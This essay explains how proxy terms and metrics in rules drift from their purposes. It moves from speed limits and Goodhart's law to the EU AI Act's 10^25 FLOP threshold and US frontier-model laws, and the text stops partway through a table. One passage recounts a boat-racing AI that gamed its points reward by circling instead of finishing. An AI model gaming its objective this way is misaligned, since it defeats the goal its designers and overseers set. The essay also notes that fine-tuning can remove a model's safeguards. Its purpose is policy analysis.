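# Proxy terms and metrics in AI governance and how they misfire

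## What a proxy is and why rules use them

Laws, company policies and draft treaties on artificial intelligence are mostly meant to prevent some kind of harm, such as a system helping someone build a weapon or a hiring tool shutting out one group of applicants. Few of them regulate the harm directly. Nobody can directly measure how dangerous an AI system is, so rule-makers write about something they can name or count instead, such as the amount of computation used to build the system, the speed of a chip, a company's revenue, a test score or the word "frontier". A proxy is a term or metric that stands in a rule for the thing the rule-makers care about, and the rule's purpose is the outcome they want. A proxy works as long as it stays closely linked to that purpose, and technology law has a long record of cases in which the link failed.

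Proxies are much older than AI, and the stock example is a speed limit. "Speed Limit 55" is an imperfect proxy for "drive safely", because a good driver on an empty road may be safe at 65 miles per hour, and nobody is safe at 50 in thick fog. In *Rules and the Rule of Law* (1991), the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer used the 55 limit to contrast two ways of instructing the police. An officer told to ticket everyone driving above 55, and nobody else, only has to establish how fast a car was going. She has no say in which speed is unlawful or which speeders deserve to go free. An officer told to "ensure safe driving" has to work out what that means at every stop.

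Montana tried the looser instruction. Its daytime rule, in the Montana Code Annotated's *Speed restrictions* (1997), required drivers to go no faster than was "reasonable and proper", taking into account traffic, brakes, the vehicle's weight and the road surface, among other things. In March 1996 a highway patrolman ticketed Rudy Stanko for driving a nearly new Camaro at 85 miles per hour on a dry and almost empty road. The patrolman thought 85 was too fast for the place but gave no opinion on what speed would have been right. The judges later asked the state's attorney general what speed would be lawful on a clear day with light traffic, and whether that was up to whichever of the state's about 190 patrol officers was on duty. He replied that it depended. The Montana Supreme Court's *State of Montana v. Rudy Stanko* (1998) struck down the speed rule as too vague to give a motorist fair notice.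 The vote was 4 to 3, according to Deseret News' *Montana's speed law too vague, court says* (1998), and the attorney general at once announced that he would ask the legislature for numbers. The limit on the interstates became 75 miles per hour, day and night, according to Deseret News' later report, *Sky no longer the limit on Montanabahn*.

A number is easier to apply than the purpose it stands for. A driver can check it on the dashboard, an officer can enforce it without deciding what counts as safe driving, and a court can later verify what both of them did. The Montana judges left the state's laws against reckless and careless driving alone, which suggests that a rule aimed directly at danger can work well enough once a driver has endangered somebody, but is much weaker at telling people in advance how far they may go. Most AI rules are meant to give that advance notice.

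The other standard example is a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park, which H.L.A. Hart imagined in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958). An automobile is plainly a vehicle, but bicycles, roller skates and toy cars are debatable. Hart called the clear applications of a rule its core and the debatable ones its penumbra. In *Positivism and Fidelity to Law* (1958), Lon Fuller challenged the idea of a core with the example of patriots who want to mount a military truck, in perfect working order, on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. Fuller thought nobody could say whether the rule kept the truck out without asking what the rule was for.

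It is unclear whether the word "vehicle" covers the bicycle. It plainly covers the truck, but applying the rule to the truck gives a silly result, so only the truck is a case where a proxy diverges from its purpose. Fuller wanted judges to reach the sensible result in such cases. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, defends the opposite choice as at least respectable. In his view, a society sometimes has to live with a bad result because the alternative is to let judges, bureaucrats and police officers rewrite rules to serve what they think, perhaps mistakenly, is best.

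### Misspecification

*The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, names this kind of failure with a term from technical AI safety, where "specification" means the problem of defining what an AI system should do. Its example from that field dates from 2016, when researchers at OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing video game called CoastRunners. They wanted it to win races but rewarded it for points, which were easier to reward than race positions. The program learned to score higher by never finishing. It drove in tight circles and picked up the same bonuses again and again, crashing into other boats and occasionally catching fire.

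AI researchers describe such a case with three specifications, and each has a legal counterpart.

| | In an AI system | In the boat race | In law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal specification | What the designers really want | Win the race | The rule's purpose |
| Design specification | What they actually build in | Collect as many points as possible | The legal text, with its proxies |
| Revealed specification | What the finished system's behaviour amounts to | Circle, crash, never finish | The rule as officials and courts interpret and enforce it |

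A rule is misspecified when, once it is interpreted and enforced, its effects fail to serve its purpose because the proxy does not track that purpose. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) similarly borrows from the field of AI alignment in using the term "regulatory misalignment".

The analogy fits law less closely than the table suggests. The OpenAI researchers knew they wanted the boat to win the race. A legislature has many members, who may ban vehicles for the sake of safety, quiet and clean air without ever agreeing how much each matters, and *The Governance Misspecification Problem* accepts that a purpose may be impossible to state in full. Law also has people who interpret and apply the text. A judge can soften a badly written statute, whereas nobody was there to interpret the boat's scoring rule in light of its purpose. The framework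 survives these differences, but a charge of misspecification is only as sound as the account of the rule's purpose. The article's survey of AI policy is more dated than its framework, because it treats Executive Order 14110, President Biden's 2023 order on AI, as the main American measure in force. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

### Underinclusive and overinclusive rules

A rule that uses a proxy is underinclusive when it misses cases that fall within its purpose, and overinclusive when it covers cases that fall outside it. Many rules are both. Schauer's example is the minimum driving age of sixteen, a proxy for responsible driving. It lets reckless seventeen-year-olds drive and bars careful fifteen-year-olds.

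Whether a rule covers too much or too little depends on its purpose. If the park authority's only concern is diesel fumes, the ban on vehicles is overinclusive, because it keeps out cars that emit none. If the concern is loud music, the ban is underinclusive, since most loudspeakers are not in vehicles. A rule with errors of either sort may still be a good rule. DeCew stresses, in a review of Schauer's book on the subject, that Schauer does not count such rules as defective. On his account, a rule exists only where people follow a generalisation even in the cases it fits badly, and someone who drops the generalisation whenever it gives the wrong answer has a rule of thumb.

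Some misfits, however, are too large to tolerate. The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 was severely underinclusive. Record companies and makers of taping equipment had argued for years over whether people could lawfully copy music at home. Congress let people copy, and in exchange added a royalty to the price of digital copying equipment. It expected digital audio tape recorders to become common in homes and wrote the Act's definitions around them. The Act covered equipment only if it could copy a "digital musical recording". The definition of that phrase excluded anything stored on an object that also held computer programs, so music on a computer hard drive didn't count.

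After music moved to computers, the recording industry's trade association sued the maker of the Rio, an early MP3 player, for ignoring the Act. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against the association because the Rio took its files from a hard drive and so did not copy "digital musical recordings". The judges followed the text even though they saw that any manufacturer could then escape the Act by passing the music through a computer first, which would "effectively eviscerate the Act".

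Nevada made the opposite mistake in 2011, with the first American statute on driverless cars. The statute, AB511, defined an autonomous vehicle as one that uses artificial intelligence, sensors and satellite positioning to drive itself "without the active intervention of a human operator". It defined artificial intelligence as the use of computers to make a machine duplicate or mimic human behaviour. Commentators soon noticed that these definitions covered automatic collision avoidance, because it briefly takes control of the car from the driver, as well as other driver-assistance systems already common in new cars. Burdensome rules meant for driverless cars therefore applied to many ordinary new cars, and the legislature had to repeal the law and pass another with a more detailed definition.

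Courts seem more willing to narrow a rule than to extend it. Schauer gives the example of a restaurant with a "No dogs allowed" sign. Using the sign to turn away a bear or a pig claims more authority than letting in a well-behaved guide dog, though he warns that the contrast may not always hold. Two examples from American technology law fit this pattern. Read literally, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a 1984 anti-hacking statute, makes it a crime for an employee to look at social media on an office computer against company policy. Judges eventually narrowed that statute, but the judges in the Rio case would not widen the recording statute. If the pattern is general, an underinclusive proxy is worse than an overinclusive one, because it stays broken until the legislature amends it.

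### Goodhart's law

The Nevada definition failed without anyone changing their behavior. Other proxies fit well until people begin to act on them. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse under pressure "for control purposes". The popular version of Goodhart's law is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, showed that this version covers at least four mechanisms, which they call regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. The four often occur together.

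Regressional Goodhart can occur without anyone behaving badly. An imperfect metric equals the goal plus some error, so selecting for high scores also selects for high error. For example, a licensing authority might waive inspections for the factories with the best scores in last year's safety audit. Some of those factories are very safe, but others were lucky on the day of the audit, and lucky scores are more common at the top of the list than in the middle.

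The size of the effect is easy to work out. Let G and the error be independent and normally distributed with the same variance, let the error average zero, and take a factory that is 2 points above average on M. Those 2 points are the sum of what G contributed and what the error contributed. Both have the same spread, so neither is the likelier source, and on average each supplies half. The factory's expected G is therefore only 1 point above average. In general,

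expected G above average = (M above average) × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(error)).

An audit whose error had a quarter of the variance of G would raise the figure to 1.6. These figures are averages, and individual factories vary around them. If G and the error both have a variance of 1, about 8 per cent of the factories that score 2 points above average on M are below average on G.

Manheim and Garrabrant call this form unavoidable for any inexact metric, but it is often tolerable. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) studied what happens as selection on the metric becomes extreme. If goal and error are both normally distributed and the goal varies more, the correlation between metric and goal among the selected cases shrinks towards zero, yet the goal itself keeps rising. They call this case benign. The outcome is worse when the error has a heavy tail,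 meaning that enormous errors are rare but not negligible, because the highest scores are then most likely due to very large errors. In one example, where large errors also tend to go with low values of the goal, the expected goal falls to its minimum as the metric rises. A rule-maker who relies on a proxy usually does not know which kind of error it has.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when cases fall outside the range where the metric was shown to track the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant mention instruments that read too low when the wind exceeds their design tolerance. An evacuation rule based on measured wind speed could serve a coast well for decades, then understate the strength of the hurricane for which evacuation mattered most. A simplified formula can fail in the same way, because the terms it leaves out are small in ordinary cases but may not be small in extreme ones.

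In the causal form of Goodhart's law, the regulator's intervention breaks the link between the proxy and the goal. Goodhart had monetary policy in mind. *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) recounts how, in the early 1970s, central banks in several countries looked for monetary measures with a stable relationship to inflation and adopted them as targets. In most cases the relationship then broke down. The central banks had observed it when nobody was targeting the measure, and targeting it introduced a new cause that was absent from the earlier data.

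Adversarial Goodhart involves other people with their own aims. In the 2000s, England set targets for waiting times in hospital emergency departments. Some hospitals cancelled scheduled operations to free staff for the emergency department. Some kept patients waiting outside in queued ambulances, or put stretchers in hallways and counted them as beds. Official figures showed that 90 per cent of patients were seen within four hours, but only 69 per cent of patients surveyed said they were. Thomas and Uminsky also describe a milder response to Soviet production targets, in which performance clustered near the target. Any AI rule that depends on a numerical cut-off gives developers a reason to do the same.

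The cancelled operations illustrate a more general reason why a single metric does damage. Resources are finite, and people can improve the metric by taking resources from whatever it omits. *Against Proxy Optimization*, by the philosopher Sven Neth, examines a model by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell in which maximising a proxy drives every good it omits down to its lowest possible level. Neth shows that this does not always make things worse overall. Suppose that what matters is the sum of two goods, x and y, and that a budget forces a trade-off between them (2^x + 2^y may not exceed 20). Someone who starts with 3 of each and then maximises x alone ends with about 4.25 of x and no y, so her total falls from 6 to 4.25. Someone who starts with 2 of each ends in the same place, but her total rises slightly, from 4. The harm depends on how good things were beforehand and on how far the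 neglected good can fall. If y may not drop below 2, maximising x ends with 4 of x and 2 of y, a total of 6. This is a reason for regulators to set minimum standards for whatever the headline metric omits.

### Poor fit, drift and gaming

Goodhart's law explains only failures that occur when somebody puts pressure on the measure. For legal rules, a broader classification by the source of the failure is more useful.

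Some proxies, such as Nevada's definition, fit poorly from the start. The cars it wrongly covered were already on sale, so a drafter could have found the error by checking the wording against a few current car models.

Other proxies fit at first but become less accurate as the technology changes. In the 1990s, the United States limited supercomputer exports using a performance score that ordinary commercial machines kept overtaking. Drones would cause the same problem for Hart's park rule today. Better drafting can only partly prevent this. Schauer draws on the philosopher Friedrich Waismann, who argued that even the most precise term can become vague when something unforeseen appears. Waismann called this feature of language open texture. Even thorough checking in 1992 would not have turned up the Rio, which is one argument for reviewing rules periodically.

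The remaining source is gaming, in which the people or states under a rule satisfy the proxy but defeat the rule's purpose. In the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to place nuclear weapons "in orbit around the Earth". The Soviet Union then pursued a system that sent missiles onto an orbital path and brought them down on their target before they had completed a circuit. This broke no promise if an object is in orbit only after it has gone round once. The missiles could approach in a way that American early-warning systems could not detect, so the United States had to extend its warning network. The Soviets did not agree to a ban that named fractional orbital missiles until 1979. A purpose clause, which states in the text what a rule is for, makes such a reading harder to defend, at least where a court can hear the argument.

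A rule can fail in more than one of these ways. The recording statute was based on a bad forecast and failed when music moved to computers. The Ninth Circuit's ruling then showed manufacturers how to game what remained of it.

Executive Order 14110 used training compute as a proxy, as several later AI laws do. Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication, that a developer uses to train a model. The order required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. This is an example of a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a legal duty or presumption applies. Like a speed limit, it is attractive because a developer can work out the number and an official can compare it with the rule. The obvious worry is drift, because computing power gets cheaper and better methods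 extract more ability from each operation. According to *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, the cost of training a simple model to classify the pictures in ImageNet, a standard collection, with 93 per cent accuracy fell from $1,000 to $5 between 2017 and 2021. If this continues, a fixed threshold will come to catch models that are no longer remarkable and miss capable ones that needed less compute.

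## The EU AI Act: training compute standing for systemic risk

Article 51 of the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, presumes that a general-purpose AI model poses systemic risk if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The Act defines general-purpose models as those that can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks, such as the models behind chatbots. The threshold is a tenth of the one in Executive Order 14110 and carries heavier duties.

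### From harm to a number

Systemic risk is the danger of large-scale harm, such as harm to public health, public security or fundamental rights, that can spread from one model into the many products that companies build on it. The Act defines this risk as "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". There is no agreed test for these capabilities, so Article 51 presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP.

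Training compute is therefore a proxy for capability, which is a proxy for harm. Either proxy can fail on its own. A long training run can produce a mediocre model, and a highly capable model may give people few ways to cause harm.

The most advanced models are a different group every few months, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that the Commission expects the level of capability required by the definition to change accordingly. But the 10^25 threshold stays the same until somebody amends it, so a model that passed it in 2023 is still above it now, however many newer models have overtaken it.

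The Act has a correction for each kind of error. If the threshold wrongly catches a model, the provider (the company that puts it on the market) may argue that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. It submits this argument with the notice it must send the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. Companies plan large training runs well ahead, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total compute before the main run starts.

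The provider bears the burden of proof. It can submit test results, or forecasts of them, to show that its model is not among the most advanced, and the Commission weighs these along with how far the model exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The Commission will reject an argument that safeguards make a capable model harmless, because it treats safeguards as a way to manage the risk, not as evidence that there is none. The duties apply while the Commission considers the case. A provider whose case is accepted must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

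To catch models that the compute threshold wrongly misses, the Commission can classify a model below it as posing systemic risk if the model has "capabilities or an impact equivalent to" those of the most advanced models. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts. The criteria are in an annex to the Act and include test results and the model's market reach. A provider can ask for a reassessment after six months.

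Designation is probably a weaker correction than letting providers above the compute threshold contest their classification, since those providers know their own models and have a strong incentive to point out a mistake. Providers below the threshold have no duty to notify anyone, so officials or the panel must notice their models themselves. It is unclear whether the Commission has yet designated a model this way.

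Classification substantially increases a provider's duties. Providers of general-purpose models must write technical documentation, inform the companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. If a model is classified as posing systemic risk, its provider must also evaluate it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattack. Open-source developers of such models also lose their exemption from the documentation duties.

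The Commission can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. That power took effect on 2 August 2026 (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Providers that put a model on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. In late August 2026 the Commission sent companies questions about safety and security, and in October it was reviewing replies from more than 30 of them, including some Chinese companies (Arab48, 2026, *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي*). It had not named the companies, and a request for information does not mean it has found a violation.

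The European Union did not change Article 51 when it amended the Act in July 2026. The Commission can also change the compute threshold by itself, through a delegated act (a form of secondary legislation), and Article 51 requires it to do so when technical progress makes this necessary. The threshold in force in September 2026 was still 10^25, according to *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of ways to govern AI models once they are in use.

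### Two more compute tests

The Commission's guidelines add two proxies. The guidelines do not bind providers, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

The European Commission also uses training compute as a proxy for whether a model is general-purpose, because developers cannot easily check a phrase like "significant generality". It treats a model as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language or turn text into images or video. The figure is based on a passage in the Act's preamble about models with at least a billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The Commission estimated the training compute of eight models of about that size and chose a typical value.

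Its own examples show how loosely parameter count tracks training compute. One of the eight models has only 600 million parameters, below the one-billion threshold, but it exceeded the compute threshold at 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP because its developer trained it on an enormous amount of text. Another has 3.8 billion parameters but took 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, which is below the compute threshold.

The Commission doesn't apply this number strictly. A model that only transcribes speech is exempt even if training it took 10^24 FLOP, and a model below the threshold is covered if it is truly versatile. A developer can therefore use the number for a quick answer and turn to the definition when that answer seems unreasonable, much as Fuller wanted judges to do with the truck in the park.

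Under the other proxy, anyone who modifies somebody else's model takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. The Commission chose a fraction because running the same extra text through a larger model takes more operations. If the modifier cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold becomes a third of 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for any other.

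This threshold is very high for the largest models. Llama 3 405B, which Meta released in 2024, took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train. A company that modifies it becomes a provider only after using about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is more than enough to train a new model above the systemic-risk line from scratch. Much smaller changes can matter for safety. Ansari notes that fine-tuning a model (training it further on a small amount of new data) can remove safeguards its developer built in. The Commission concedes that few modifications now meet the threshold and describes it as mainly forward-looking. The threshold works well if its purpose is to keep thousands of small companies from writing compliance documents for minor changes, but for now it is badly underinclusive as a way to catch dangerous modifications.

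### How to count the operations

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token in the training text, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction (one multiplication and one addition) and about four more to work out how each parameter should change. That gives an approximate formula, which the European Commission recommends for large models of the usual design:

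training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Meta's model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens. So

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP,

nearly four times the threshold. Austria's regulator RTR gives the same figure, according to Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*.

DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, needs more care. It has 671 billion parameters, but its design activates only about 37 billion of them for any one token. Only the active ones cost operations. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so

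6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP,

a third of the threshold. Anyone who put all 671 billion parameters into the formula would get about 6 × 10^25 and conclude, wrongly, that the model was far above the line.

A developer can also estimate training compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their top speed and the share of that speed they achieved. In one of the Commission's examples, a developer trained an image generator for 200,000 chip-hours. If each chip can do 300 trillion operations a second and runs at half that speed in practice, the total is about 10^23 FLOP. The Commission accepts estimates accurate to within 30 per cent, so a developer that estimates 8 × 10^24 in good faith may have used a little over 10^25.

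Deciding which operations belong in the total is harder. The preamble mentions all computation meant to improve a model's capabilities before deployment, including the main training run, fine-tuning and the production of synthetic data (text that another model writes for use in training). The Commission's general rule is to count everything that contributed. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10, the compute used for the other 90 still counts. A developer that builds on an existing model's parameters must also include the compute that produced them.

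The Commission also lists activities that a developer may leave out of the compute total. Some are uncontroversial, such as tests that only measure the model, and failed experiments that taught the researchers something. Others contribute a good deal to the finished model, so leaving them out affects how well the total tracks capability.

### Where compute and capability part ways

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), an external study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, provides solid evidence from 231 language models that larger training runs go with better next-token prediction. But compute correlates only weakly with average performance across many tasks, and it does not reliably predict performance on any single task. This is a problem for a safety law because the worst dangers tend to involve a particular task, such as helping somebody make a pathogen.

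The link between compute and capability also changes over time, because better methods keep lowering the compute needed for a given level of capability. Nobody knows exactly how fast, and Erben and colleagues point out that measuring the rate by experiment is prohibitively expensive. The table gives figures for a model at the EU threshold under two assumed rates, a threefold and a sixfold efficiency gain each year.

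| Gain in efficiency per year | Gain over three years | Compute needed in 2026 to match a 10^25 FLOP model of 2023 | Compute needed in 2023 to match a 10^25 FLOP model of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 27 times | 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP | 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 6 times | 216 times | 4.6 × 10^22 FLOP | 2.2 × 10^27 FLOP |

At the slower rate, a developer in 2026 could match a 2023 model trained at the threshold with about 4 per cent of the compute. At the faster rate, the developer would need less than 10^23 FLOP, the level below which the Commission no longer presumes that a model is general-purpose. The two estimates differ by a factor of eight after three years, so a regulator adjusting the threshold for efficiency would be guessing within a wide range. Gains also vary from task to task, so an average is a poor guide to any one dangerous skill.

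Reasoning training has further weakened the link between training compute and capability. A developer takes a model that has finished its main training run, has it attempt problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, and reinforces whatever led to correct ones. OpenAI's o1 was an early example. On the 2024 edition of a qualifying exam for the US mathematical olympiad, OpenAI reported an average score of 12 per cent for its earlier model GPT-4o and 74 per cent for o1. OpenAI hasn't published the training compute of either model, but a rough figure can be worked out for R1, a reasoning model that DeepSeek built on V3 and reported to perform close to o1. About 20 per cent of R1's compute went into the stages after the main run, according to an estimate cited by Erben and colleagues. If V3's 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP made up the other 80 per cent, the total was about 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP, less than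 half the EU threshold.

The operations used in reasoning training count towards a model's total, but some of the important operations behind a distilled model don't. In distillation, a developer trains a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a larger "parent", and the Commission leaves the parent's training compute out of the student's total. Suppose a company trains a model with 70 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens of ordinary text and 1 trillion tokens written by a parent the size of Llama 3 405B. Training the student takes 6 × 70 billion × 11 trillion, or about 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP. Generating the parent's text takes about two operations per parameter per token, or 0.8 × 10^24 FLOP. The total is 5.4 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the 10^25 threshold, although the parent took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train.

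If the parent's text is publicly accessible, even the 0.8 × 10^24 isn't counted, because synthetic data on the open web may be impossible to distinguish from other data there. Compute used to train reward models isn't counted either. These are separate models that score another model's answers during training and so affect what it learns.

The Commission has practical reasons for these exclusions. A company may not know how much compute went into someone else's parent model, and if every student model's total included its parent's, small, weak models would soon be counted as exceeding 10^25. But the exclusions also let developers increase capability while keeping the total down. Erben and colleagues warn that each such definition creates an incentive for designs that technically comply but defeat the purpose of the count. Developers need not be acting in bad faith, since distillation makes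 a model cheaper to run and they would use it anyway.

Finally, a model can become more capable after training ends, and the Act's measure of training compute doesn't capture this. A user who uses more compute for inference, which means running the finished model, can have it reason for longer or attempt a problem many times and keep the best answer. Ansari suggests that a capability that would take 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers straight away might take only 10^24 in one that uses more compute at inference. He gives no measurements to support these figures, so they illustrate the problem without establishing its size. A model of modest ability can also do much more once somebody gives it a memory, a web browser and software that lets it act step by step.

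When a model's capability comes from inference rather than training, the user pays for it again with every task, so fewer people can afford the most dangerous uses. This somewhat eases concerns about mass misuse, but does very little to ease concerns about a well-funded group or the developer's own use of the model.

Ansari also lists four ways that Pistillo and Villalobos had identified to get around a compute threshold. A developer can fine-tune a smaller existing model, reuse components of existing models, expand a small model into a larger one, or use a lot of compute at inference. The Commission's guidelines deal fairly well with reuse and expansion, because a developer has to count the compute used to produce any parameters it takes over. Because of the one-third rule, the guidelines leave fine-tuning of somebody else's model largely uncovered, and they don't cover heavy inference at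 all.

### Whether to raise or lower the threshold

People who want to update the threshold disagree about whether to raise or lower it. More efficient training is a reason to lower it, because capable models then need less compute. A regulator's limited staff is a reason to raise it. Developers have used efficiency gains to train larger models rather than to spend less, so more and more models exceed any fixed threshold.

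In a 2025 paper, Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast how many models would exceed training compute thresholds. They projected the total compute that developers would devote to training, then used past patterns to estimate how developers would divide it between large and small runs. They expected between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI models, had identified more than 30 by June 2025. They also expected between 45 and 148 models above 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in several American rules, by the end of 2028. They estimated that a threshold covering models within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far would cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year. The forecast depends on investment continuing to grow. Developers could also shift their spending from training to inference, which would lower the count without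 making the models any safer.

Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU threshold to 10^26 FLOP, though their study does not represent the Commission's position. They argue that the current threshold covers too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk, and that the Commission would do better to examine the 10 to 20 most advanced models thoroughly. They add that a capability may become less dangerous once people have built defences against it, sometimes with the help of other AI models. If Kumar and Manning are right, a threshold of 10^26 would cover well over 20 models before the end of 2028, so a single increase would not keep the number that low for long. Erben and colleagues propose reviewing the threshold twice a year and also suggest tying it to the largest known training runs.

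Whether the threshold should rise or fall depends on its purpose. If the purpose is to examine the newest and most capable models, in order to learn what is coming, the threshold should rise with the leading developers' training compute, which grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. If that growth continued, a threshold of 10^25 in 2023 should have risen to between 6 × 10^26 and 1.3 × 10^27 by 2026. If the purpose is to cover every model that has reached a certain level of capability, the threshold should fall as training becomes more efficient. By 2026 it should have fallen to 3.7 × 10^23 if efficiency grew threefold a year, or 4.6 × 10^22 if it grew sixfold. The lowest figure for the first purpose is about 1,700 times the highest figure for the second, so no single threshold could serve both.

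The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, which suggests that it is aimed at the newest ones. On that reading, Erben and colleagues are right to want a higher threshold. But the Act is also meant to protect public health and safety, and a 2024 model that could help somebody make a pathogen could still do so in 2027. Adaptation reduces some dangers more than others. Software companies can fix the vulnerabilities that an old model can find, but it is hard to see what would make instructions for a pathogen obsolete. Under a higher threshold, such older models would be covered only if the Commission designated them, and designation also depends on comparison with the most advanced models. The Commission could still designate an older model for having an "equivalent" impact, though nobody has tested how broadly that word can be read.

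### Compute as a first filter

The main defence of compute thresholds gives them a more limited role than critics assume. Lennart Heim, who co-wrote the Joint Research Centre study, had argued with Leonie Koessler in 2024 that training compute should be used as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look, not to determine what safeguards those models need.

Erben and colleagues set out the advantages of compute for that limited job. A developer can estimate it before training begins, when there is no model to test. It rises with cost, so the duties fall on companies that can afford them, and a student project will not cross the threshold by accident. An outsider can check it, at least in principle, without seeing the developer's methods. And a developer that cuts its training compute to avoid the duties generally gets a weaker model. Distillation and reasoning training have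 reduced that loss of capability.

Checking a developer's declared compute is harder in practice. Erben and colleagues suggest comparing the developer's estimate from the formula with its estimate from the hardware, and asking cloud companies for their records, though the legal authority to request those records is unclear. They would also investigate any model that performs unusually well for its declared compute. This would flag developers that had lied about their compute and honest developers that had found a more efficient method, and regulators should want to know about both.

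By Ansari's account, the computer scientist Sara Hooker considers compute thresholds shortsighted because they ignore improvements at inference and assume a stable relationship between compute and risk. She holds that more compute does not always bring more risk. If she is right, raising or lowering the threshold will not fix these problems. Ansari agrees that training compute no longer determines capability among the leading models, but he keeps the threshold as a preliminary screen alongside controls on how people run and use models.

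Hooker's objection is decisive against a law that relies on compute alone. It is weaker against Article 51, which lets providers contest the presumption and lets the Commission designate models below the threshold. The law is most vulnerable where the threshold misses a risky model, because no review follows automatically. Catching too many models is a smaller problem, since the harmless ones can be exempted on review. R1, trained with an estimated 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP, already fell below the threshold and could have been covered only by designation.

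## US frontier AI laws: compute and revenue standing for dangerous developers

California, New York and Illinois regulate "frontier" models, which each state defines as models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP of compute, ten times the EU threshold. Unlike the EU, these states provide no way to correct for the threshold's errors. Officials cannot add a dangerous model that falls below it, and developers cannot exempt a model above it by arguing that the model is harmless. All three laws also use a second proxy, annual revenue, to decide which developers have heavier duties.

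### How "frontier" became a number

In ordinary use, a frontier model is one of the most capable models of its time. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI used the word in roughly that sense when they founded an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, in July 2023. Two years later, a California State Assembly analysis still described frontier models as the largest and most powerful AI systems. This definition stays current as the technology advances. But it is little help to a company that needs to know, before paying for an enormous training run, whether a law will apply to the resulting model, because the answer would depend on what its competitors released in the meantime.

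The federal government acted first. Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), defined a "dual-use foundation model" as a broadly trained model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performed well at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health, or that somebody could easily modify to do so. One of its examples was a model that made it substantially easier for non-experts to produce a biological weapon. The definition therefore included the danger itself, but there was no agreed test for that danger, and the order fell back on training compute thresholds to decide which models developers had to report to the government. The thresholds were 10^26 FLOP for most models and 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences, and they were to apply until the Secretary of Commerce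 set better conditions.

The biological threshold was a thousand times lower because a model that works only with DNA or proteins may be dangerous at a much smaller size. Evo 2, a DNA model that the Arc Institute and its partners released in February 2025, has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion letters of genetic code. By the usual formula, its training took about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP, which is 22 times the order's biological threshold but only about 2 per cent of its general one. President Trump had revoked the order a month before the release.

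California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill by state senator Scott Wiener, based its thresholds on compute and cost, with no description of danger. It applied to models that took 10^26 FLOP and at least $100 million to train, and to modified versions on which somebody had spent $10 million or more, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. Developers would have had to be able to switch off the models they controlled and to submit safety plans to the state attorney general, who could have held them liable for harm, as the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reported. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024.

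Exactly a year later, California enacted SB 53. Its text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as "a foundation model that was trained using" more than 10^26 operations. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 now define it in almost the same words.

| Instrument | Proxy | Purpose | Main duties | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 FLOP, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Warn the federal government of models that threaten security or public health | Report on training and safety tests | Revoked January 2025 |
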